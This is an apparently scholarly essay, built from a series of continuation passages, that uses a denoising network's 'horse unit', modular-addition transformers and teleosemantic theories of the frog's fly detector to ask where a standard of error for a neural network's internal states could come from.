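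A related proposal takes typical performance as the norm. According to Garson, Christopher Boorse holds that a trait's function is its statistically typical contribution to a goal of the biological system that contains it. In the collection of 1,000 images, the horse unit fired on 45 of the 50 cows at night, so firing is its typical response to such a cow and its silence on the other five is abnormal. A researcher could instead count over all 535 firings. Of these, 490 (92%) were responses to horses, so the 45 responses to cows look abnormal. Choosing between these counts amounts to choosing between the labels "horse or cow at night" and "horse". Typicality also changes as damage spreads, so if a faulty update reached nine in ten copies of the network, the intact copies would count as abnormal.

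Boorse's view includes a goal as well as a statistic. Gualtiero Piccinini rejects both causal roles and selected effects (the effects for which evolution or learning kept a part). In *Teleological Functions* (The Brains Blog, 2021), he defends an improved account of functions as contributions to goals. This is somewhat plausible for organisms, which at least work to keep themselves alive. The denoising network does nothing comparable, so its goal would have to come from its training or from the people who use it.

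### Mechanisms that are already for something

Garson argues that people who call something a mechanism have usually already assigned it a function. In what he calls the functional sense, a system is a mechanism for an activity only if that activity is its function. A dolphin's fin can catch in a net, but biologists don't describe the fin as a mechanism for getting entangled. By the same reasoning, heart disease is a disruption of the mechanism for circulating blood and has no mechanism of its own.

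He argues that this way of talking makes for better science. A body can go wrong in many more ways than it can work. A researcher who knows how the neural tube folds in a healthy embryo can explain several birth defects as different interruptions of the folding, and may predict others. She would miss these connections if she looked for a separate mechanism behind each defect. Similarly, one good account of how a network recognises horses might explain its responses to night-time cows, deer in fog and rocking horses.

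If mechanistic descriptions were always functional in this sense, they would already contain a standard of error, and the sceptic's first premise would be false. But the standard doesn't come from what the parts do. In 2013 Garson excluded only causal roles, and left open whether functions depend on past selection, design or present contributions to fitness. In *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, Garson makes them depend on history. On this view, if a molecule-for-molecule double of a person came into existence spontaneously, its heart would pump blood but would contain no mechanism for pumping. Presumably two networks with identical weights could differ in the same way, and then no probe or ablation could show which of them had a mechanism for detecting horses.

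Defenders of causal roles can also say that what counts as "broken" depends on the function assigned. Garson grants that they could say the thyroid's function is to regulate blood pressure and high blood pressure results from its disruption, or that its function is to cause high blood pressure and normal pressure results from its disruption. He finds this consistent but unlike how scientists talk. Even toxicologists who want to kill pests describe their poisons as disrupting the animals' normal functions, although on the causal-role theory they could describe a pest's body as a device for absorbing poison. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, likewise argues that physiologists rely on a notion of normal, proper function that Cummins didn't capture. These are good reasons to think that biology needs more than causal roles, but they are weaker for networks, because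 researchers have no comparable agreement about what the parts are for.

Garson also distinguishes a broken device, which can't perform its function because of how it is made or what has happened to it, from one that is merely in the wrong circumstances, such as an unplugged blender. If the horse unit's function is to detect horses, its response to the cow at night might be more like the unplugged blender's failure, with nothing wrong in the unit itself.

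### Miscomputation

A standard developed for computing machines might suit a neural network better than one developed for organs such as kidneys. Coelho Mollo's *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation* defends the teleomechanistic view of computation, which Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski also hold. On this view, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its internal states according to a rule. It miscomputes if a defect or an overload makes it compute *g* when its function is to compute *f*. If it stops computing altogether, it has malfunctioned without miscomputing.

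Coelho Mollo argues that causal structure alone can't support this distinction, because it contains no norm. A device that was meant to compute *f* but computes *g* still has a causal structure suited to computing *g*. Something else has to make *f* the right function, and he appeals to design or selection.

Whether a network has computed correctly depends on the choice of *f*. Suppose the horse unit's activation is *h* = max(0, 2*m* + 1.5*d* − 1), where *m* is 1 if the picture shows a mane and *d* is 1 if it shows a dark four-legged outline. For the cow at night, *m* = 0 and *d* = 1, so *h* = 0.5 and the unit is active. If *f* is the rule in the trained weights, a chip that returns 0.5 has computed correctly. An overheated chip that returns 0 has miscomputed, even though an inactive horse unit fits a picture with no horse in it. But if *f* is the rule that maps each grainy photograph to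 its clean original, a network can follow its weights exactly and still compute the wrong function.

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski make a similar distinction using a classification from Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero. An error can lie in the computation, in the hardware, or in the conditions in which a sound system operates. Bielecka and Miłkowski put failures due to misrepresentation in the last group, where the system has computed what it was supposed to compute. That description fits the case of the cow at night if somebody has settled what the network was supposed to compute.

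*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this tradition to deep networks (XAI is short for explainable AI). Rabiza's main examples include research at OpenAI by Cammarata and colleagues (2021) on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They traced the connections into a family of neurons that respond to curves and worked out how earlier line detectors feed them. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to match this design. On identical synthetic images, the hand-built curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones, which is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the causal roles of the parts.

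Rabiza goes further and calls deep networks teleofunctional mechanisms, "defined by their 'purposes' or 'ends'". He argues that computing systems are designed to compute, and that a deep network does so by transforming numbers according to a rule it learned in training. This purpose is real, but it is too minimal to show that the horse unit is ever wrong, because a network that labels every cow a horse still transforms its numbers according to its learned rule, just as a more accurate network does.

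Rabiza says that the parts of a network develop specialised roles during training, and that designers often don't anticipate these roles. The designers' intention to build a computing system therefore can't be what gives the horse unit the purpose of detecting horses. Suppose the hand-built and trained curve detectors both responded to a bent row of separate dots. Cammarata and colleagues could call the hand-built detectors' response an error, because they had built those neurons to detect curves. Nobody built the trained neurons for anything so specific, so any purpose they have would have to come from the training process or from the people who use the classifier. Rabiza's explanatory strategy doesn't depend on settling this, since researchers can analyse a network's parts without deciding what those parts ought to do.

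### Failed predictions

A system's own later behaviour might also supply a standard. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes that if an observer's horse neuron fires when she sees a cow in the dark, this is a mistake if and only if it leads her to make bad predictions, such as about what a flashlight would reveal. If she confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow, she was wrong. If she had expected brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal probability, the neuron might just mean "horse or cow at night".

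This separates the two labels, which correlation couldn't do. Two hypothetical networks each see a scene and then predict what it will look like with the lights on. As before, 490 of the 535 firings of each network's horse unit are to horses. When the unit fires, the first network gives a horse a probability of 0.99, and the second gives it 0.92. Scored by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to what appeared, the first loses about 0.57 bits per firing on average and the second about 0.42. The first network uses the firing as a sign of a horse and has a large loss for each cow. The second allows for the cows, and over the whole collection its predictions are about as good as that unit permits.

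The proposal works best when the later input has the same form as the prediction, so that a computer can compare the two pixel by pixel. The denoising network makes no such comparison. It receives one picture, produces one output and keeps the same weights, and it never receives a picture of the cow in daylight. A researcher could switch on a light and compare the output with a new photograph, but the training target was the clean version of the same dark photograph, which a horse-like outline might match fairly well. She has to decide which picture the output was a prediction of before she can say that the prediction failed.

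A pre-trained language model's weights are also fixed in use, but while it reads a document, each new token either matches its last prediction or doesn't. An internal state can pass this test by helping the model predict false claims, such as those in a flat-earther's post. When the model generates text, it draws each next token from its own predictions, so the tokens hardly test those predictions at all.

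Another commenter suggests asking whether later pressures would remove the response. For example, if a friend pointed out the cow's horns, the person would stop taking such animals for horses. But nothing will remove the response from a network that never changes after training.

### Conflict and self-correction

Contradictions between a network's states might also reveal errors without an outside judge. But a researcher needs to know what the states represent before she can find a contradiction, unless the network itself treats them as incompatible. Suppose a second unit signals horns while the horse unit is active. Horses have no horns, so at least one of the two states seems to be false, though the conflict alone doesn't show which. But if the first unit represents "horse or cow at night", there is no conflict, since cows can have horns.

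Bielecka and Miłkowski hold that a system has representations only if it responds to whether its own states are accurate. They draw on Fodor's observation that frogs snap at small pellets as readily as at flies and cannot tell that they were wrong, whereas a person who makes a mistake can recover. A Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, responds to changes in speed but cannot detect errors in its own measure of speed. A controller that compared two independent speed indicators could detect such errors and then adjust.

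They conclude that many trained networks lack any such detection, because the networks stay unchanged while people use them. That conclusion seems hasty for language models, whose activations change with every new piece of text even though the weights don't. A chatbot that runs a program it has written, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line has responded to a discrepancy of some kind. Experiments would have to show whether anything inside it tracks the accuracy of a particular state. The conclusion seems right for the denoising network, in which case the horse unit doesn't represent anything and so isn't wrong about the cow.

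Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, reach the same conclusion about feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without returning. They say that if such a network classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it has correctly indicated wrinkles. They also object to basing the standard on history, because the past lies outside the system and can't have a causal role inside it. So they want the system to be able to discover its own mistakes.

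They propose that a representation stands for something hidden whose properties may or may not show up when the system checks. The concept of salt consists of patterns such as "tasting, salty" and "looking, white". If half of a pattern is present, the system expects the other half. It may infer salt if at least one pattern is complete, none is half-complete, and nothing unexpected appears.

They simulated a small circuit that works this way, with units for "salt" and "sugar" that inhibit each other. When "looking" and "white" are active, the salt unit can switch on and keep itself active. If "tasting" then becomes active without "salty", an error unit signals the missing element. A second kind of error unit signals elements that are present but shouldn't be. The error units inhibit the concept units, so the circuit can drop a hypothesis without outside help. The simulation shows that a simple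 network can do this, but not that trained networks do. They also built the patterns that define salt into the circuit.

An arrangement like this would narrow down what the horse unit means. If a researcher activated a horn detector by hand and the network responded by shutting off the horse unit, "horse or cow at night" would then seem to be the wrong label, since horns are no evidence against it. "Horse or hornless cow at night" would still fit until the network had a check that separated those animals too. The salt circuit has the same limitation. Potassium chloride is white and tastes salty, so the circuit would accept it as salt without activating any error unit. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether "salt" means table salt or anything white and salty, and the circuit doesn't distinguish between the two.

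A system can also pass all of its own checks while being wrong about nearly everything it represents. For example, a car's navigation network might receive its camera and satellite signals from a recording made in another city. Its representations of the street, the signs and the next junction are consistent with each other, its predictions match the rest of the recording, and its checks detect no error. Yet almost anyone would say that it is wrong about where the car is.

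Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya can reply that they require only that a system be able to detect its mistake in principle. If somebody stopped the recording, the navigation network's existing checks would register the conflict. The denoising network has no such checks, so showing it more pictures would not lead it to detect a mistake. By this standard, the navigation network would be wrong and the denoising network would not, which is a reasonable way to divide the two cases.

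But other inputs could set off the same checks when the network is right. If someone played the recording to a car whose position estimate was correct, the network would replace a true state with a false one. Internally, that change would look exactly like a correction. To count only the first change as discovering a mistake, the theorist has to say which inputs are trustworthy, and she can't determine that from the network's own checks.

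## Recovered algorithms as the source of a standard

A pocket calculator can't detect its own mistakes, but people can define them as departures from the program somebody wrote for it. Nobody writes the program of a trained network, but interpretability researchers can sometimes work out which algorithm its weights implement. The standard of error might then come from the network itself, and any departure from the recovered algorithm would be a mistake.

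An algorithm is more specific than a causal-role function because it gives a value at every step for every input. But researchers recover the algorithm from what the network does, including any mistakes it makes.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave this problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57, and who now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

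- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All her earlier sums fit both functions. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

Kripke rejects the obvious reply that she was disposed to answer 125 all along. He argues that a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If a man regularly forgets to carry, and his dispositions determine which function he is computing, then he is computing some other function perfectly rather than adding badly. Kripke's more general objection is that what someone means should determine what she ought to answer, whereas a disposition determines only what she will answer.

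Kripke argues that building a rule into a machine doesn't settle what counts as an error. Gears slip and wires melt, and calling the result a breakdown assumes that the machine was meant to run a particular program. A designer who wanted the wire to melt at that point would say that the machine had worked.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered an algorithm in unusual detail. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves 7. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right.

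The network adds in roughly the way a clock does, where three hours after ten is one o'clock:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* becomes the pair cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to *a* goes round the circle exactly *k* times, so the remainder takes care of itself.
2. It adds the two angles, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
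3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder.
4. It does this for several frequencies, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

The main network used five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14 alone, 7 (the correct answer to 100 + 20) scores 1, and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4.

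Interventions supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with simple trigonometric formulas, which increased the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Suppose a network of this kind outputs 8 for 100 + 20. The trigonometric algorithm gives 7, so on the proposal the network has made an error. But we can define a function *f* that is the same as addition modulo 113 except that *f*(100, 20) = 8, and the network computes *f* perfectly. A researcher can run all 12,769 pairs, so Kripke's point about finite dispositions doesn't apply here, but his point about mistakes still does, because the complete record includes the 8 without showing whether it is an error.

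A defender of the proposal can reply that the network contains rotations as well as producing outputs, and *f* leaves the rotations out. The stray answer probably also has a separate cause. Nanda and colleagues found that the main network first memorised its training pairs, for about 1,400 passes through the data. The trigonometric circuit then grew until about pass 9,400, after which the memorised solution faded because training also penalised large weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats memorising and generalising circuits as two families within one network. If a researcher removed what was left of the memorised solution, the network might then answer 7.

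She would have learned where the 8 came from, which is a useful discovery for anyone who wants to repair the network. But at pass 1,000 the memorised solution, not the rotations, was producing nearly all of the network's right answers. If the two circuits disagree about some pair at pass 5,000, the network contains both algorithms, and an output that doesn't match one may match the other. She presumably sides with the rotations because they get the sums right, so her standard comes from addition.

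### An algorithm that gets sums wrong

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a second algorithm instead of the clock method. Which one a network learned depended on its width and on how much its design relied on attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in its input.

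The Pizza algorithm also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a twelve-hour clock face, the pairs that add up to the same answer all have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line on which the midpoint lies. The score for answer *c* is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the clock algorithm's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and it falls to zero when they are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. For both pairs, Pizza gives every possible answer a score of zero, even though the sums are 8 and 10.

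No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some are nearly opposite, and the networks were more likely to add these pairs incorrectly. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on the others.

Suppose a twelve-hour network uses Pizza with a single circle, and a stray weight happens to push its answer for 1 + 7 towards 8. The network has got the sum right by departing from its algorithm, so under the proposal, the right answer would count as an error. A defender could say that the standard was always addition and Pizza is just a poor way of meeting it. That seems sensible, but it means the standard no longer comes from the recovered algorithm.

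The evidence did at least distinguish the two algorithms. In the network reduced to single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. If that is right, a network that switched from Clock to Pizza halfway through a sum would have departed from the Clock algorithm while still following the abstract one.

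### Matching a network to an algorithm

Most networks are harder to read than these, so researchers often guess an algorithm first and then test whether the network carries it out. Many use causal abstraction for this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to part of the network's activity, and changing the variable has the same effect on the output as changing that activity.

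Suppose a network reads two pairs of letters and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A researcher suspects that it first computes whether the left pair matches (*L*), then whether the right pair matches (*R*), and answers "yes" when *L* and *R* agree. Given AA BC, *L* is true and *R* is false, so the answer is "no". Given DE FF, *L* is false.

To test this, she runs the network on AA BC but replaces the activations she thinks carry *L* with those from a run on DE FF. In the algorithm, the same swap makes *L* false while *R* stays false, so the answer changes to "yes". The network passes this trial if its answer also changes to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

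Suppose she runs 1,000 trials and the IIA is 95%. All 50 mismatches used activations from runs where the left pair was O and Q, which the network treated as matching. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes the choice this leaves. Either the network misrepresents O and Q, or *L* really means "the letters match, or they are O and Q", in which case the IIA is 100%.

The pattern of the mismatches doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Fifty mismatches scattered at random would look more like noise, and fifty from one pair of letters would look more like a rule, but mistakes can be systematic too. A child who always reads Q as O is still misreading it. A low score could also mean that the researcher overwrote slightly the wrong activations.

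By interpretability's own standards, a mismatch between an explanation and the network usually counts against the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that the internal states it gives match the network's own. They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, but accept that it may include memorised answers and faulty rules of thumb. If so, it would include the confusion of O and Q. A researcher who uses the faithfulness criterion to find the algorithm therefore needs some other standard to fault the network for the remaining 5%.

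### Several algorithms at once

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation even when a network makes no errors. They trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

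They first listed every sub-network that computes XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each one's neurons as logic gates (simple operations on 0s and 1s, such as AND and OR), and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. They also started from algorithms, testing only two candidate formulas for XOR, and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula.

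One neuron in a similar network can be read in two ways, both consistent with everything the network does. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The neuron signals "not both" if a researcher draws the line between "off" and "on" at −0.003, and "neither" if she draws it at 0.321.

However, the two readings can differ on whether the neuron is in error. Suppose its activation for the input 1, 0 is normally 0.2, and a little noise raises it to 0.4. On the "not both" reading, the neuron was correctly on and stays on. On the "neither" reading, it should be off, but the noise has switched it on, so its state is now false.

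As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so more demanding tasks may leave fewer readings. These are toy networks, and some of the rival explanations differ only slightly. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

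One proposal is that researchers might not need a unique explanation if the ones they have let them predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for many purposes, but it works less well for judging whether an internal state is wrong, because two explanations can predict the same outputs and give conflicting descriptions of the state.

### Any algorithm, given a complicated enough map

A causal abstraction also needs a map that says which activations correspond to which variable. In the simplest case, each variable has its own neurons. More often, researchers allow a linear map, which lets a variable correspond to a direction across many neurons. The definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated maps, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if researchers use them.

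They proved that any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The most important are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, and that the network can still produce every possible output from each layer. Roughly, the proof works because a layer's state determines the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. Because every output is still reachable, the map can also translate back after a swap into a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

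The theorem shows that when researchers can choose any map, agreement under interventions adds very little to agreement on ordinary inputs. It applies only when the network and the algorithm already agree on those inputs, so it doesn't show that a network that gives a wrong sum is following the rules of addition.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that couldn't do the task. One task was the letters example with lists of numbers in place of letters. Their most complicated map gave an IIA of over 80% for a network with random weights. They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the other person. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the complicated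 maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to models of every size before any training.

A model with random weights doesn't contain a method for working out who got the mango, so the map must have been computing the answer. Sutter and colleagues found further evidence of this when they tested a map on names that weren't used to fit it, and the IIA was low. A researcher can therefore reject many bad maps by testing them on new cases. Linear maps were also more reliable, because they fit well only once a model had learned the task.

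A linear map that scores 95% leaves mismatches that look like errors, but given this result, a more complicated map might remove them without any change to the algorithm. Anyone who calls them errors has to explain why the linear map is the right one. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

### Choosing the simplest algorithm

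Most people would choose the simplest algorithm that fits well. This rules out quus, the function *f* and maps that perform the whole computation themselves. Simplicity also seems to correspond to a real property of networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes measurements by DeMoss and colleagues (2024) of networks that memorise first and generalise later. A network's complexity rises while it memorises and falls just as it begins to generalise.

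Simplicity doesn't always narrow the explanations to one. Several remained in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. How simple an algorithm looks also depends on how one describes it. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency, so researchers concluded that the method was more complicated than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these researchers were using the wrong mathematical tool.

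According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, the networks turn multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does. When the paper describes the networks in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies matter and the method looks simple. Looking for a simpler description led to a better explanation here. But a researcher who chose the simplest description available before that discovery could have settled on a different algorithm, and might then have listed different errors for the network.

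Suppose one candidate rule is clearly the best, as seems to be the case for the network that answers 8 to 100 + 20. A table of the network's 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule for addition is far shorter, and the exception adds only about 20 bits, enough to specify one pair and one wrong answer, so addition is obviously a real pattern in what the network does.

But a complete description needs those 20 bits whether the researcher calls them an error or an extra clause in the rule. Its length is the same either way, so she can't use simplicity to decide between the two. Simplicity is still a good way to divide the record into a rule and some exceptions.

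Exceptions to a simple rule are not always mistakes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate structure with an idealised pendulum, whose position follows a short equation. Friction makes a real pendulum lose height with every swing, so it departs from the equation, and we say that the equation is incomplete.

Kripke thought that appealing to simplicity missed the point. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what a person meant, but the sceptic is asking what fact the hypotheses are about. David Lewis offered a bolder reply in 1983. He held that some properties and functions are objectively more natural than others, and that their naturalness partly determines what a person means. On this view, someone means plus rather than quus partly because plus is more natural.

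Applied to the network, this would favour addition over *f*. However, Lewis was interpreting people, who mean something by their words and want to get their sums right. The recovered algorithm was supposed to settle, among other things, whether a network means anything by its outputs. Without a reason to think it does, the most natural function that approximates its behaviour may be no more a standard for it than the equation is for the pendulum.

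Suppose a shop uses a network to add up the prices of two items. The network returns the correct sum except for 30 pairs of items, where its total is one pound lower. The simplest algorithm that describes it is addition with 30 exceptions. If the shop offers a one-pound discount on those pairs, the exceptions are correct, and a network that followed plain addition would overcharge customers. Suppose another shop has no discounts, but a corrupted file has left its network with exactly the same weights. Researchers would recover the same simplest algorithm from both networks, but only the second shop's totals are wrong. The two cases differ in how the exceptions got into the weights and in what each shop wants to charge.

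## Training history as the source of a component's function

If the first shop trained its network on old receipts, the 30 exceptions are there because they brought its totals closer to those receipts. Nothing they do explains why they are in the second shop's network. Some philosophers define a part's function as the effect for which evolution, learning or training kept it, called its selected function. On this view, the exceptions have a function in the first network but not in the second.

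Philosophers developed this view for organisms. Under Karen Neander's 1991 definition, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. Hearts both pump blood and make a noise, but their function is to pump because that is why they were selected. A stopped heart has the same history, so its function is still to pump blood, even though it fails to do so. Definitions of function based on causal roles can't easily allow for this kind of failure.

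Teleosemantics extends the idea from organs to representations, and derives what a state is about from selected functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard a function sets is meant to be purely descriptive. A heart "should" pump only in the sense that natural selection preserved hearts because they pump, which doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. This suits theorists who want to explain error without relying on an interpreter.

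### What the frog's signal means

The standard example is a frog catching flies. Its visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and the response makes the frog shoot out its tongue, even when the moving thing is a pellet someone has flicked past it. On the crude causal theory, the signal would therefore mean "fly or pellet". On a teleosemantic theory, the response to the pellet can count as an error, because the ancestors' detectors spread because the things they picked out were usually food, and pellets never helped any frog to survive. This holds even for a frog in a laboratory where only pellets move, since the signal's meaning doesn't depend on how often the frog now encounters flies or pellets.

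Dretske turned to functions in 1986 because indication, as he had defined it, could never be wrong. He proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but then found a difficulty. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Evolution kept the magnets because they led the bacteria to such mud by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. A person holding a bar magnet above the bacteria can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate mud with little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local field.

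Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, its state can't be about any fixed list of nearer signs. The trained horse unit would fail this test, because it detects horses only by manes and dark outlines and can't learn other signs once training has ended.

The frog's signal has the same ambiguity as the magnets. The detector responded to small dark things, which led the frog to catch flies, which fed it. Each step helps to explain why frogs have the detector, and each suggests a different content:

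| What the signal means | A pellet flies past | An edible dark beetle flies past | A brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly | Error | Error | Error |
| Frog food | Error | Correct | Error |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Error |

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory implies that the frog's signal means "frog food". She treats a representation as a message from a producer, here the visual system, to a consumer, here the mechanism that controls the tongue. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led evolution to preserve that consumer. The tongue mechanism's job is to feed the frog, which it could do only when food was in front of the frog. Critics reply that success also depended on the fly carrying no disease and no crow standing nearby, so the signal should mean something absurdly specific. Millikan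 answers that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about disease or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of signalling their absence.

Neander looks instead at the visual system, which produces the signal. Evolution can only have kept that system for sensitivities it had, and the system was sensitive to how things looked, never to their nutritional value. So the signal means "small, dark, moving thing" and the response to the pellet is correct. She adds a condition so that the signal isn't about the light that reaches the eye. The system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way around.

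David Papineau starts from desires. He holds that a desire is for the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and that a belief is about the condition that guarantees the success of actions based on it. If a hungry person's belief sends her to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in it. Frogs presumably don't have beliefs and desires of this kind, and in 1998 Papineau doubted that the signals of such simple creatures have any determinate content, though he later changed his mind. Others have proposed that the content of the frog's signal is "fly", or a combination of all the properties that mattered. Bergman (2021) accepts the indeterminacy and compares it to ordinary vagueness.

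Millikan's and Neander's accounts differ on the horse unit in much the same way. Suppose the training photographs included horses at night but no cows at night. For Millikan, the later layers are the consumer, and they reduced the loss because the clean photograph contained horse-shaped patterns whenever the unit was active. If the clean photograph of the cow doesn't contain such patterns, the unit was wrong. For Neander, the unit's function is to respond to the features it was sensitive to, which were manes and dark four-legged outlines. The cow has such an outline, so the unit was right.

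Neither theory quite gives the content "horse", because the loss compares pixels and a photograph of a good statue would have served the network just as well. Neander's extra condition even counts against "horse", because training rewards the network only for its pixels, and responding to horses is a means of getting them right.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

Natural selection requires a population. For example, antelopes with a more useful form of haemoglobin leave more offspring than other antelopes. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, which has no rival versions to compete with.

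Few teleosemantic theories insist on competing organisms, because evolution can hardly have selected a concept such as "fridge". Garson argues that it can be enough for some items to last while others don't, even if nothing reproduces. This would cover a brain that keeps some connections between its cells and loses others. Nicholas Shea (2018) considers the outcomes that a system produces. They must be robust, which means that the system achieves them from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised them. And the system's internal parts must have relations to the environment that it can exploit, such as correlations. (Shea also allows for functions that come from design.)

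To see how a single weight update fares, take the earlier formula for the horse unit, *h* = max(0, 2*m* + *vd* − 1), where *m* marks a mane, *d* marks a dark four-legged outline and the weight *v* is 1.5. A training picture shows a horse at night with no visible mane, so *h* = 0.5. Suppose the network's output isn't horse-like enough, so that a slightly higher *h* would reduce the loss, at a rate of 0.4 per unit of *h*. Then

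∂*L*/∂*v* = ∂*L*/∂*h* × ∂*h*/∂*v* = −0.4 × 1 = −0.4

With a step size of 0.1, *v* rises from 1.5 to 1.54. The weight on manes stays the same because the picture has no mane.

The first factor measures how the unit's activity affects the loss through the later layers, and the second depends on what the unit was responding to. If the later layers didn't use the unit's output, the first factor would be zero and *v* wouldn't change. So *v* changes because of an effect the unit has, which is the kind of explanation a selected function requires. The two factors also correspond roughly to the two sides of the dispute about the frog, since Millikan looks at what the consumer does with a signal and Neander looks at what causes it.

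A single update doesn't meet Garson's condition, because both connections are still there and one is slightly stronger. A long run of updates may come closer. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which changes the update rule to

*v* ← *v* − *η*(∂*L*/∂*v* + *λv*)

where *λ* is a small positive constant. The extra term shrinks the weight a little at every step, so it stays large only as long as the training data keep pushing it up. In the modular-addition network, the memorised solution faded under such a penalty while the rotations remained. That looks very much like some parts lasting because of what they do. Without a penalty, a weight that no longer helps could remain indefinitely, as an emu still has wings although it no longer flies.

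Shea's conditions also require more than one update. A single picture provides no range of inputs, so it can't show that an outcome is robust, but thousands of varied pictures can. Gradient descent seems to be a clear case of learning from feedback, one of his stabilising processes.

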